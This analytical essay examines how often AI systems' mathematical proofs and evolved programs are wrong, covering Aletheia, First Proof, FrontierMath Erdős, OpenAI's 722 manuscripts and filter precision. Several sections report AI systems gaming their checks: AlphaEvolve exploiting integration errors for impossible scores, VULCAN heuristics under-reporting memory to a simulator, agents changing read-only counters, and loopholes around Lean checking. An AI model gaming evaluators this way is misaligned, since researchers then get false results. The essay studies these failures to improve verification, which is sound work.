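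Arguments that AI speeds up science often cite cases where it was faster than a human, but leave out the time experts spend checking wrong answers, looking for subtle errors and searching for earlier work. DeepMind researchers quoted by InfoQ (2026) call reliability "the primary bottleneck" to scaling up AI assistance in research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept an agent that solves fewer problems if its answers were more accurate.

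Lean could have done part of the checking. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a discussion among Lean users started by Asher (2026), Joseph Myers argued that having AI systems formalise their own proofs would help to separate the 137 flawed responses from the 63 technically correct ones. Barreto replied that he had pushed for automatic formalisation, but that the team had decided against it because someone would have had to check that each formal statement was right. Formalisation would also have been difficult because only a tiny part of the research literature has been translated into Lean, and many proofs depend on the rest. Lean would not have caught the misread problems or the rediscoveries.

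### Newer runs and stronger models

The 68.5% figure comes from a system built on a November 2025 Gemini model, which Feng and colleagues describe as substantially weaker than its January 2026 replacement. With the January model, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 Mathematical Olympiad-style problems, and 96% of its answers were right by the graders' scoring. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were right.

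The better model explains only part of the large gap between these figures and the 31.5% on Erdős problems. Exercises have known solutions and carefully worded statements, whereas the Erdős problems were unsolved, or at least not known to be solved. The model could find correct proofs for fewer of them, so a larger share of what passed the checker was likely to be wrong.

A closer comparison comes from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers they had not yet published. The team ran Aletheia on it twice in February 2026, with a different Gemini model each time. Both runs returned solutions to the same six questions. According to the majority of the experts consulted, four of the six were right in one run and five in the other. The team emphasises the result from counting only the better answer to each question, which is six out of six. Counting every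 response, 9 out of 12 were right, an error rate of 25%.

Twelve responses to six questions are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. One of the three failures again came from misreading the question, and two of the seven experts who judged one of the nine successes disagreed with the majority. Still, the 25% error rate is far below 68.5%, and the questions were of real research interest.

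Error rates can't be calculated from most of the later news about Erdős problems. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. Its article *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, obtained a solution from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Neither report includes the number of failed prompts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a more systematic test by Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of 68 open problems, with proofs checked by Lean.

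The largest run on research problems so far is OpenAI's. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. About half were unverified at release, so the share of wrong ones is unknown.

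## Research-level proofs checked by Lean and by referees

Aletheia's 68.5% error rate is for prose proofs that had already passed a language-model checker. In 2026, researchers also ran two other kinds of test. In the first, a system gets credit for an open problem only if Lean accepts its proof. In the second, expert referees grade the system's finished prose proof. Failing the first means the system produced no proof that Lean accepted, while failing the second usually means its proof was wrong or incomplete.

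### Two of 68 open problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom published in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from 652 open problems on his website. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it, so the set is much harder than the website's full list. According to Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular.

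Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of 68 conjectures in advance and reported the outcome for each. They were responding partly to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about the evidence on AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could try to prove the conjecture or its negation. It worked without internet access, but it had Lean, other mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 research papers. A separate program called Comparator then checked any proof the system submitted, in four steps:

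1. It compiles the submission in isolation, so that code hidden in the proof cannot change the verdict.
2. It compares the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, with a trusted copy.
3. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.
4. It runs the whole proof through Lean's core again.

The second step stops a system from proving an easier theorem that only resembles the conjecture, or from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

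A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's result on problem 74 concerns graphs that are nearly two-colourable, meaning that any part with n points needs only a few edges removed before two colours are enough. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grows with n. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. Its other result, on problem 126, is a proof about the prime factors of sums of pairs of whole numbers.

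Astra also disproved problem 1 during the standard run, but the result doesn't count towards the score because it went over the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At the true prices the disproof cost $405.

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

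### Further attempts outside the standard run

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, some with larger budgets or different settings. Over all attempts, including the standard run, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
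| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | – |

Adamczewski and Bloom do not treat these figures as a benchmark score, because the budgets, settings and numbers of attempts varied, but the figures help to interpret the standard result of two successes in 68. Astra resolved conjectures 74 and 126 every time it tried, always for less than $300, which suggests that the standard result was not luck. Every success on the other three conjectures cost more than $300. A repeat of the standard run would therefore probably give a score of two again, while a larger budget could raise it.

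The table contains 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7%, but few of the conjectures had a success rate near this average. The chance of failure depended far more on the problem than on luck within a run. Ten of the successes came from two conjectures that Astra resolved every time. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and resolved none, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1.7% per attempt (at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent).

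The standard run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The cost per conjecture was higher partly because many of the later attempts went to conjectures that Astra had already resolved or would never resolve.

### Failing to answer and making a false claim

In the standard run, Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures, or 97%. Each of those 66 attempts reached the spending limit without an accepted proof, so none of them gave readers a false result. The 97% is therefore not an error rate in the same sense as Aletheia's 68.5%.

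Astra may well have written many wrong proofs during its attempts. The system can keep revising its work until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out, and the score counts only the outcome, regardless of how many drafts were faulty. The 97% therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate among Astra's raw candidates, just as a count of unsuccessful FunSearch runs can't be used to estimate how many programs crashed.

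A system may also leave a blank because it found a valid argument but couldn't translate it into Lean. Rebuilding the published theorems that an argument relies on can take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Systems also get no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians would often value that result.

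Lean can still accept a valid proof of a badly translated conjecture. Fifty of the 68 formal statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. An automatic process produced the other 18, and Bloom compared each of them with the original problem. Translation mistakes occur even in *Formal Conjectures*, which is carefully reviewed. Its team regularly runs a system called AlphaProof to try to prove or disprove the statements, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistakes in the statements.

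This seems unlikely for Astra's five results, because Bloom has worked through the arguments and written an informal account of each. He cautions that mathematicians have not yet properly digested them.

### Nine of 353 formal statements

An earlier and larger test used the same kind of check. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues describe language models as too unreliable for much research mathematics and propose formal proofs as a remedy. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine, or 2.5%.

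The nine statements come from seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others. Adamczewski and Bloom checked what the system had settled in each case.

| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled |
|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself |
| 26 | The problem itself, by disproving a weaker version, which is a stronger result |
| 741 | Two readings of the word "density" in one part, but not a third |
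| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | Only a variant, which Erdős had also posed |

The first four problems are clear successes. Bloom's website now lists problem 741 as solved too, though one reading of it remains open, and problems 12 and 138 are still open. One could defensibly count the system's successes as nine statements, seven problems or four problems. Lean accepted all nine proofs, so faulty mathematics explains none of the differences between these counts.

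The 2.5% is close to Astra's 3%, but the two figures are weak evidence of which system is better. The community chose which statements to formalise, and some of the 353 are easy variants. Bloom chose his 68 for their difficulty, after AI systems had already solved some of the easier problems on his website.

### First Proof: finished proofs and expert referees

The second round of First Proof comes closest to measuring how often a recent system's finished proof is wrong before anyone outside checks it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten new problems from mathematicians' own research. Unlike the Erdős problems, each already had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, written by its contributors.

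One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three came from university teams, one at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one at UCLA and one at Princeton. Each team wrote code that calls publicly available models many times and organises their work. The First Proof team ran all four systems itself so that nobody could help them. Each system had 24 hours to turn ten problem statements into ten finished papers of up to 12 pages.

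The systems produced 39 papers. The missing one was due to a technical fault in the ETH and Aarhus system on problem 6. Thirty expert referees, three per problem, graded the papers in June 2026 without knowing which system had written which. At least two of them read each paper. The editors then gave it one of four ratings:

- Essentially flawless, with only matters of style left to discuss.
- Minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct.
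- Major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- Rejection, for a strategy that nobody could clearly save.

The first two count as passes. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. On two more, at least one paper needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in geometry.

Seven out of ten is the share of problems solved by at least one of four systems, so it overstates how reliable any single paper was. The summary results give a range for the rate per paper. Three systems solved problem 2, and at least one solved each of six other problems, so at least nine papers passed. At most 27 passed, which would require all four systems to have solved all six of those other problems. Between 31% and 77% of the finished papers therefore failed.

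The true failure rate was probably not near the lower end of that range. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the 39 papers to test automatic checkers, but it leaves out all the papers from one of the four systems because each contained many errors. If none of that system's papers passed, at most 21 of the 39 did, and at least 46% failed.

Only seven of the ten problems received a pass from any system, so even the best system fell short on at least three. The ETH and Aarhus system returned no paper for problem 6, so its rate depends slightly on whether that problem is counted. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which compares newer systems with these four, keeps it in the denominator. That is reasonable when counting solved problems, but the system made no false claim on problem 6.

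Three features of the test affect what the failure rate means.

The First Proof team removed easy problems. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several models, including less powerful versions of GPT-5.5, with a time limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the ten problems on the final list. The same systems would probably have failed less often on an ordinary selection of research lemmas.

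A paper could also pass while still needing minor corrections, so the share of papers with at least one mistake was probably higher than the share that failed. On the other hand, referees judged originality, exposition and citations as well as correctness, though the team asked them to give correctness the most weight.

At least some of the university systems checked their own papers before submitting them. Like the 68.5% for Aletheia, the failure rate therefore describes what remained after internal checks, not the raw candidates.

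### What the referees found

The referees repeatedly saw papers that covered the routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. Some papers asserted without justification that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". Others cited publications that did not contain the results attributed to them. Aletheia, which used a different model and had a different checker, made both kinds of mistake on the Erdős problems.

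This pattern makes a proof hard to judge from a quick reading, because most of the text may be correct. After the first round, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said he had reacted to some mistakes by thinking, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes him on how difficult the checking had been. Referees normally treat an author's command of the vocabulary as a sign of competence, but that sign is much less reliable with these systems.

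Some papers also failed to credit earlier work. Problem 2 resembled one that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published, and all three successful systems adapted his earlier proof to the new setting. Several papers on the problem copied his phrasing, sometimes line by line, along with his invented terms and the letters he used as labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. Such a paper could still be mathematically correct, in which case it counts as an error only if the goal is a publishable article rather than a correct theorem.

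Among the successes, one system solved problem 5, about random processes, with a new approach that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. Systems did best when a problem had a similar structure to published work.

The referees did not always agree, so *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* gets reliable labels by keeping only the papers on which they did. Adamczewski and Bloom cite this subjectivity as a drawback of grading by hand, along with the effort of repeating it for every new system. But referees can assess proofs in fields where Lean's library is thin, and they can tell a repairable proof from a hopeless one.

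### The first round and the option of giving no answer

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, was less formal. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions for anyone to attempt and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The organisers did not grade the attempts or check that the AI systems had worked without human help, so the published results come from the participants and the experts they consulted.

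OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about five of the solutions were correct after expert review. Aletheia had four or five solutions accepted per run, out of the six it returned.

The two systems therefore solved a similar number of problems. If all ten of OpenAI's attempts count as claims, about half were wrong, compared with a quarter of Aletheia's responses. Much of that gap could come from the four problems on which Aletheia gave no solution. The comparison is rough, because different experts judged the two sets and OpenAI did not necessarily vouch for every attempt it shared. But it illustrates how a system can lower its error rate without solving more problems, by withholding answers it cannot support.

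The second round gave the systems little reason to leave doubtful problems unanswered, since the rules called for ten solutions and scored a wrong paper no worse than a missing one. A rule that subtracted points for wrong proofs would reward leaving such problems unanswered, so failure rates under the two rules would not be comparable.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 include both formal proofs and unchecked prose. They are the results from about 4,000 problems that the company judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

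Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not. OpenAI told Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research, that it published about 50% of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The figures may differ because OpenAI counts some other checks as full verification.

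OpenAI acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors. It describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company promised to correct errors quickly and will keep the earlier versions public.

The first corrections came a day later. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs and correcting claims to updating a citation.

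The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate. Some of the revisions were minor, and the three withdrawals stem from one mistake. More importantly, the count includes only errors that someone has found, and one day is very little time to read 722 research papers. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti relays OpenAI's account that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

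By late November, independent checking was still patchy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. These may also be more likely than average to contain errors, because if OpenAI tried to formalise more results than it managed to, the faulty proofs would be among those left over.

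Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. This suggests that the Lean proofs are unevenly spread across subjects. Other readers had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

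*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists 11 OpenAI preprints and reports that OSVerify, a language-model checker, found mistakes in every one. One OSVerify agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. The notes' author, Shurui Liu, presents OSVerify as one of his group's systems, and the summary of the result doesn't explain how the group chose the 11 preprints or how serious the mistakes were. A strict checker can find something to correct in many sound papers, so this result doesn't establish a 100% failure rate.

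None of these checks used a random sample, so they cannot give an error rate for the manuscripts without Lean proofs. First Proof's failure rate cannot substitute for one, because it comes from older systems that had to submit a paper for every problem, while OpenAI selected its 722 manuscripts from a much larger set of attempts.

Little is known about the model's work on the thousands of other problems. It could have ended without an answer, with a proof that OpenAI recognised as wrong, or with a correct result too minor to publish. Only the wrong proof would be a false claim. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would at least give outsiders the number of problems attempted, needed to calculate an error rate.

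## How filter errors change the value of a pass

The value of a pass depends on how rare right candidates are and how often the filter makes mistakes. Even if OpenAI published every problem its model attempted, readers could not work out how many of the 722 manuscripts are right without also knowing how often the company's checks let a wrong proof through. The same applies to a high-scoring program from an AlphaEvolve search.

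### Precision and the base rate

Three numbers determine a filter's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are right:

- p is the base rate, the share of candidates that are right before the check.
- s is the share of right candidates that the filter accepts.
- f is the share of wrong candidates that the filter accepts, or its false-pass rate.

Out of N candidates, pN are right and the filter accepts psN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and the filter accepts (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the right passes by all passes gives

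precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, with a pass as the evidence.

Suppose one candidate in a million is right (p = 0.000001) and the filter never rejects a right one (s = 1). If the filter catches 99.9% of wrong candidates, then out of a million candidates, about 1,000 of the 999,999 wrong ones pass along with the single right one, so only about one pass in a thousand is right.

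| False-pass rate f | Wrong candidates accepted per million | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 99% |

For even odds, f has to be about as small as the base rate itself. The reason is easier to see if the formula is written in terms of odds, the ratio of right to wrong:

odds after a pass = p / (1 − p) × s / f.

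A low base rate makes the first factor tiny, and only a large s/f can make up for it. Since s cannot exceed 1, f has to be very small. Rejecting some right candidates lowers precision much less than passing wrong ones. In the last row of the table, a filter that rejected half of the right candidates would still have a precision of 98%, while a hundredfold rise in f would cut precision to 50%.

FunSearch could work even though successes were very rare, because its fixed code made invalid cap sets almost impossible, so the false-positive rate f should have been close to zero. A filter that checks a prose proof or a simulated computer system has many more chances to make a mistake.

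If a problem has no solution, p is zero and every pass is false, however good the filter. Adamczewski and Bloom report that FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection run by the research organisation Epoch AI, comes with an estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

### Aletheia's false-pass rate

The counts that Feng and colleagues published for 700 Erdős problems put a lower limit on f for a language-model checker. Among the responses that passed Aletheia's internal check, graders found 137 flawed and 63 technically correct. If at least 63 of the 700 responses were correct, at most 637 were wrong. The false-pass rate was therefore at least

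137 / 637 = 21.5%.

This minimum assumes that the checker was right to reject every response to the 488 problems where none passed. If some of those responses were correct, or if Aletheia never finished a response to some of the problems, there were fewer wrong responses in total and the false-pass rate was higher. The 637 also includes the 12 responses that passed but were too ambiguous to grade. Leaving them out raises the minimum slightly, to 137 / 625, or 21.9%.

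The calculation counts one response per problem, but Aletheia could revise a rejected draft and submit it to the checker again, so the 21.5% describes the whole loop of writing, checking and revising rather than a single verdict. If each problem went through ten wrong drafts and the checker's errors were independent, a checker that accepted 2.4% of wrong drafts would pass 21.5% of the problems.

The calculation also relies on the graders' judgment. If 20 of the 137 "flawed" proofs were in fact correct but badly explained, the minimum would fall to 117 / 617, or 19%. "Wrong" here means mathematically flawed, so it excludes the 50 correct answers to misread problems. Counting those as wrong would raise the minimum to 187 / 687, or 27%.

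Because s is at most 1 and f is at least 21.5%, the loop multiplied the odds of a technically correct response by at most 4.7. An increase of that size is useful when perhaps one response in ten is correct, but in a search with one right candidate per million, the same filter would accept about 215,000 wrong candidates for every right one.

### Why the top score is riskier than a random pass

The precision formula gives the probability that a randomly chosen pass is correct. Program searches usually report the highest-scoring candidate, which is more likely than a random pass to have an incorrect score because of an evaluator error.

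Suppose half of all candidates pass correctly, and one in 100,000 triggers an error that gives it a higher score than any correctly scored candidate can reach. About one pass in 50,000 is then false. But the top-scoring candidate is false if any candidate triggers the error, and the chance of that among n independent candidates is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner is false |
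|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

In this example, a longer search finds better valid candidates, but its winner is less likely to be valid. In an evolutionary search, this decline may happen sooner than the table suggests, because a program that exploits a filter error slightly can become the parent of others that exploit it fully.

Small random errors in scoring also tend to make the best score too high. Suppose all candidates are equally good, but their scores contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 points too high, and the best of a million about 4.9.

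Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan analysed a related limit in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). If a system generates answers until one passes an imperfect check, a larger budget makes a pass more likely without making the accepted answer more likely to be right, because that probability is the precision of the check.

Georgiev and colleagues met the selection problem in the first task they gave AlphaEvolve, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap over a range of shifts. The evaluator estimated each overlap by numerical integration, which can be very inaccurate for a function that varies sharply. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited these errors and got an impossibly high score.

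Mathematicians had already proved that the true score cannot exceed 0.411, which makes a large error easy to spot. A false score just above the previous record of 0.37 would have been much harder to notice. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models in some of their setups.

### When the evaluator trusts the candidate

A cache is a small, fast store for data that a computer is likely to need again, and an eviction heuristic decides what to remove when the cache is full. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write fifty such heuristics in an evolutionary search and tested them in a cache simulator.

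Each heuristic had to report how many bytes of extra data it kept for each stored object, and the simulator used this number to decide whether another object would fit. The team inspected the code and found heuristics that reported too few bytes. The paper's appendix says all fifty did, while its main text says only that several did, including the best one. Some reported 16 bytes but used up to 40.

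If a heuristic under-reports the extra data it stores with each object, the simulator lets the cache hold more objects than it should. For example, a cache of a million bytes has room for 7,142 objects of 100 bytes when each carries 40 bytes of extra data. If the heuristic reports only 16 bytes, the simulator lets in 8,620, about 21% more. With objects of 4,096 bytes, the advantage shrinks to about 0.6%.

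According to the evaluator, the search improved by 3% to 5.1% on a simple rule that removes the object that entered first. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the false reports. After they corrected the reports by hand, the best heuristic still beat the simple rule by 1.2% to 13.66%. The correction should have lowered the gain, but the top of the range rose, so the two ranges presumably come from different comparisons and don't show how much of the original gain was false.

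For this error, f was 100% because the simulator accepted any number it received. Running the same test again would not have helped, nor would generating more candidates if they all made the same mistake.

The team then tried Claude Code, an agent that could read the simulator's source code. None of its ten heuristics used the same loophole, but four changed internal counters that they were only allowed to read. One heuristic also contained a bug that freed the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The simulator has two functions for removing objects, and the bug was in the one the evaluator never used.

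Dwivedula and colleagues responded by limiting what the model can write. In their Vulcan system, the model writes a short function that ranks objects or calculates a value, and trusted code handles the record-keeping. The function must be in Anvil, a restricted language with no memory allocation, pointers, recursion or unbounded loops, so it cannot free memory twice or run forever.

Restrictions can also exclude good candidates. In an earlier test, a standard rule preselected eight objects, and the model's function could only choose which of them to remove. None of the heuristics had a safety fault, but when the first-in rule preselected the objects, the best heuristic improved on that rule by at most 0.19%. Vulcan's less restrictive design produced much larger gains, with as few as half the cache misses of the comparison rules in some settings. Anvil guarantees that a heuristic runs safely,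 but the heuristic's measured gain may not carry over to new data.

### Numerical matches and exact checks

Some evaluators compare numbers as a proxy for checking whether two mathematical expressions are equal. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani et al., 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Many require an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate but not express in closed form. The evaluator accepts a formula if it matches the known value to 20 digits, or fewer if fewer are available.

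A random wrong formula has roughly a 1 in 10^20 chance of matching 20 digits, but some near-matches have mathematical causes. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 significant digits.

Formulas that broke the benchmark's rules were much more common than coincidences. A program can match every digit by calculating the original integral numerically, but this adds nothing new to mathematics. Wang and colleagues therefore use a language-model checker to reject forbidden methods. They also show the models at most five significant digits of the answer, which makes it harder to fit a formula to the number.

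GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, got credit for ten solved problems, and the checker rejected 50 of its answers that had passed the numerical test. If the checker was right about all 50, at most one in six of the model's answers that passed the numerical test followed the rules. GPT-5.4 Pro had 43 such rejections and Claude Opus 4.6 had 13. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker may miss subtle loopholes or reject valid but unusual answers.

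The paper calls formulas that survive both checks "high-confidence conjectures until proven". Experts have verified the benchmark's six new results, four of which are formulas. One of these formulas matches the known value to 140 digits, and the paper outlines a derivation for it. The derivation is better evidence than the extra digits because it explains why the two sides should be equal.

An exact calculation can close some numerical loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal width, if they tried their first problem again. The overlap between such a function and a shifted copy changes linearly as the shift moves from one whole multiple of the width to the next. An evaluator can therefore find the smallest overlap from a finite number of sums, with no gaps in which it could miss a spike. The team has not reported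 a second attempt at this problem, but the same restriction led to better bounds on several related ones.

For the 593 spheres that touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, the evaluator added a penalty for every overlapping pair. A perfect arrangement has a penalty of zero, but rounding often makes exactly zero impossible to reach. The team found that a total penalty below about 10^-20 was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. An approximate pass below that threshold could therefore count as a real one, but this required a mathematical argument specific to the problem.

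### Second checks and hidden test cases

If two filters each accept 0.1% of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, only one wrong candidate in a million passes both. Georgiev and colleagues used a second check when AlphaEvolve arranged thin triangles, each leaning at a different angle, to cover as little area as possible. They calculated the area with a geometry library, then estimated it from many sample points.

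A numerical bug in the library would probably make the two results differ. But if the team had defined the triangles incorrectly, both methods could agree on the area of the wrong shapes. Language-model checkers' repeated failures in the strict step-level verification study suggest that they may share even more of their errors.

Hidden test cases can expose candidates that fit only the cases used in the search, like some of the evolved solvers in *FrontierOR*, but passing them cannot prove a general claim.

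The task in Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* was to write an algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one. These are knots that are not already untied but can be untied by changing a single crossing, so that the upper strand goes underneath. The verifier, Epoch's name for its evaluator, ran the algorithm on 300 hidden diagrams, and the algorithm had to classify all of them correctly within an hour.

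An algorithm that is wrong about 1% of similar knots would have a 5% chance of passing. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 74%. If a search tried 100 algorithms, each with a 1% error rate and independent errors, there would be a 99% chance that at least one passed. Epoch recognised that an AI system might pass by combining many ad hoc methods, without a real breakthrough, and considered adding harder examples if that happened.

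Epoch AI withdrew the problem from its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems on 31 July 2026. According to the collection's change log, it removed this problem and one other because the verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". This could mean that the verifiers would accept wrong solutions, reject right ones, or do both. The change log contains no report of an actual false pass.

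The other problem, Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities*, was to find a certain kind of surface with more than seven singular points. A month before the removal, Epoch said that its verifier could not yet handle one method of constructing such surfaces. At least part of the trouble may therefore have been a low s rather than a high f.

### What formal proof leaves open

Lean avoids many of these problems because it checks every step of a proof rather than a sample of cases. But a search system can also find loopholes in the software around the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a Lean file can run code while it compiles, and that one setting turns off the normal check by Lean's core. They used Comparator, which compiles the file in isolation and then rechecks the whole proof, so neither loophole should work.

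The AI agent also worked in a separate container, and only its proof file left that container, so changes to its own copy of Lean or the mathematical library could not affect the verdict. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust Lean's core, Comparator and the isolation software, since a bug in any of these could produce a false pass. However, one program that everyone uses is easier to examine than a new verifier for every problem.

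Even a perfect proof checker would not catch misread questions. Removing all of Aletheia's flawed responses and keeping every technically correct one would have raised the share of passes that answer the intended problem only from 6.5% to 21%. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that an expert still has to compare a formally verified proof with the meaning of the original question.

Formal proof can also lower s, because a system may have a correct argument that it cannot translate into Lean. Losing some good candidates matters little in a program search that has many, but a system that finds only one correct argument for an open problem would have no result if it lost that one.

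## What high discard rates say about trusting an unverified output

People often receive a new proof or program from an AI system without a Lean check or an expert's report. Published failure rates don't settle how far to trust it, because they measure very different things.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Out of | Filter or repair already applied | Failure rate | Is a failure a false claim? |
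|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues | Search ends without a 512-string cap set | 140 runs | Evaluator | 97% | No |
| Novikov and colleagues | No improvement on the best known result | More than 50 problems | Evaluator | About 80% | No |
| Chacón Sartori and Blum | Function does not compile | 315 functions | Possibly retries | 6.7% | No |
| Kitharidis and colleagues | Program gives no usable score | About 102,000 programs | None | 30.4% | No |
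| Kitharidis and colleagues | Program does not beat its parent | All offspring of valid parents | None | About 85% | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Program fails in the evaluator | 5,400 to 10,800 programs | Agents' own tests in some runs | 1.2% to 2.4% | No |
| *FrontierOR* | No answer that meets every constraint | 900 large cases per model | Up to five rounds of debugging | 31% to 91% | Sometimes |
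| Feng and colleagues | Proof is fundamentally flawed | 200 graded responses | Language-model checker | 68.5% | Yes |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | Paper needs major revisions or is beyond repair | 39 papers | Some systems' own checks | 31% to 77% | Usually |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | No accepted proof | 353 formal statements | Lean | 97.5% | No |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | No accepted proof from GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures | Lean | 97% | No |

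Only the rates for Aletheia (68.5%) and First Proof (31% to 77%) are directly relevant to whether to trust a finished answer, because in both cases most failures were proofs that a system had presented as correct. The highest rates in the table mainly measure how hard the problems were, since those searches ended without a false claim.

A user discovers the compile errors and crashes by running the program. Running it may not reveal some of the failures in *FrontierOR*, because a solver that ignores a capacity limit can return a delivery plan that looks finished.

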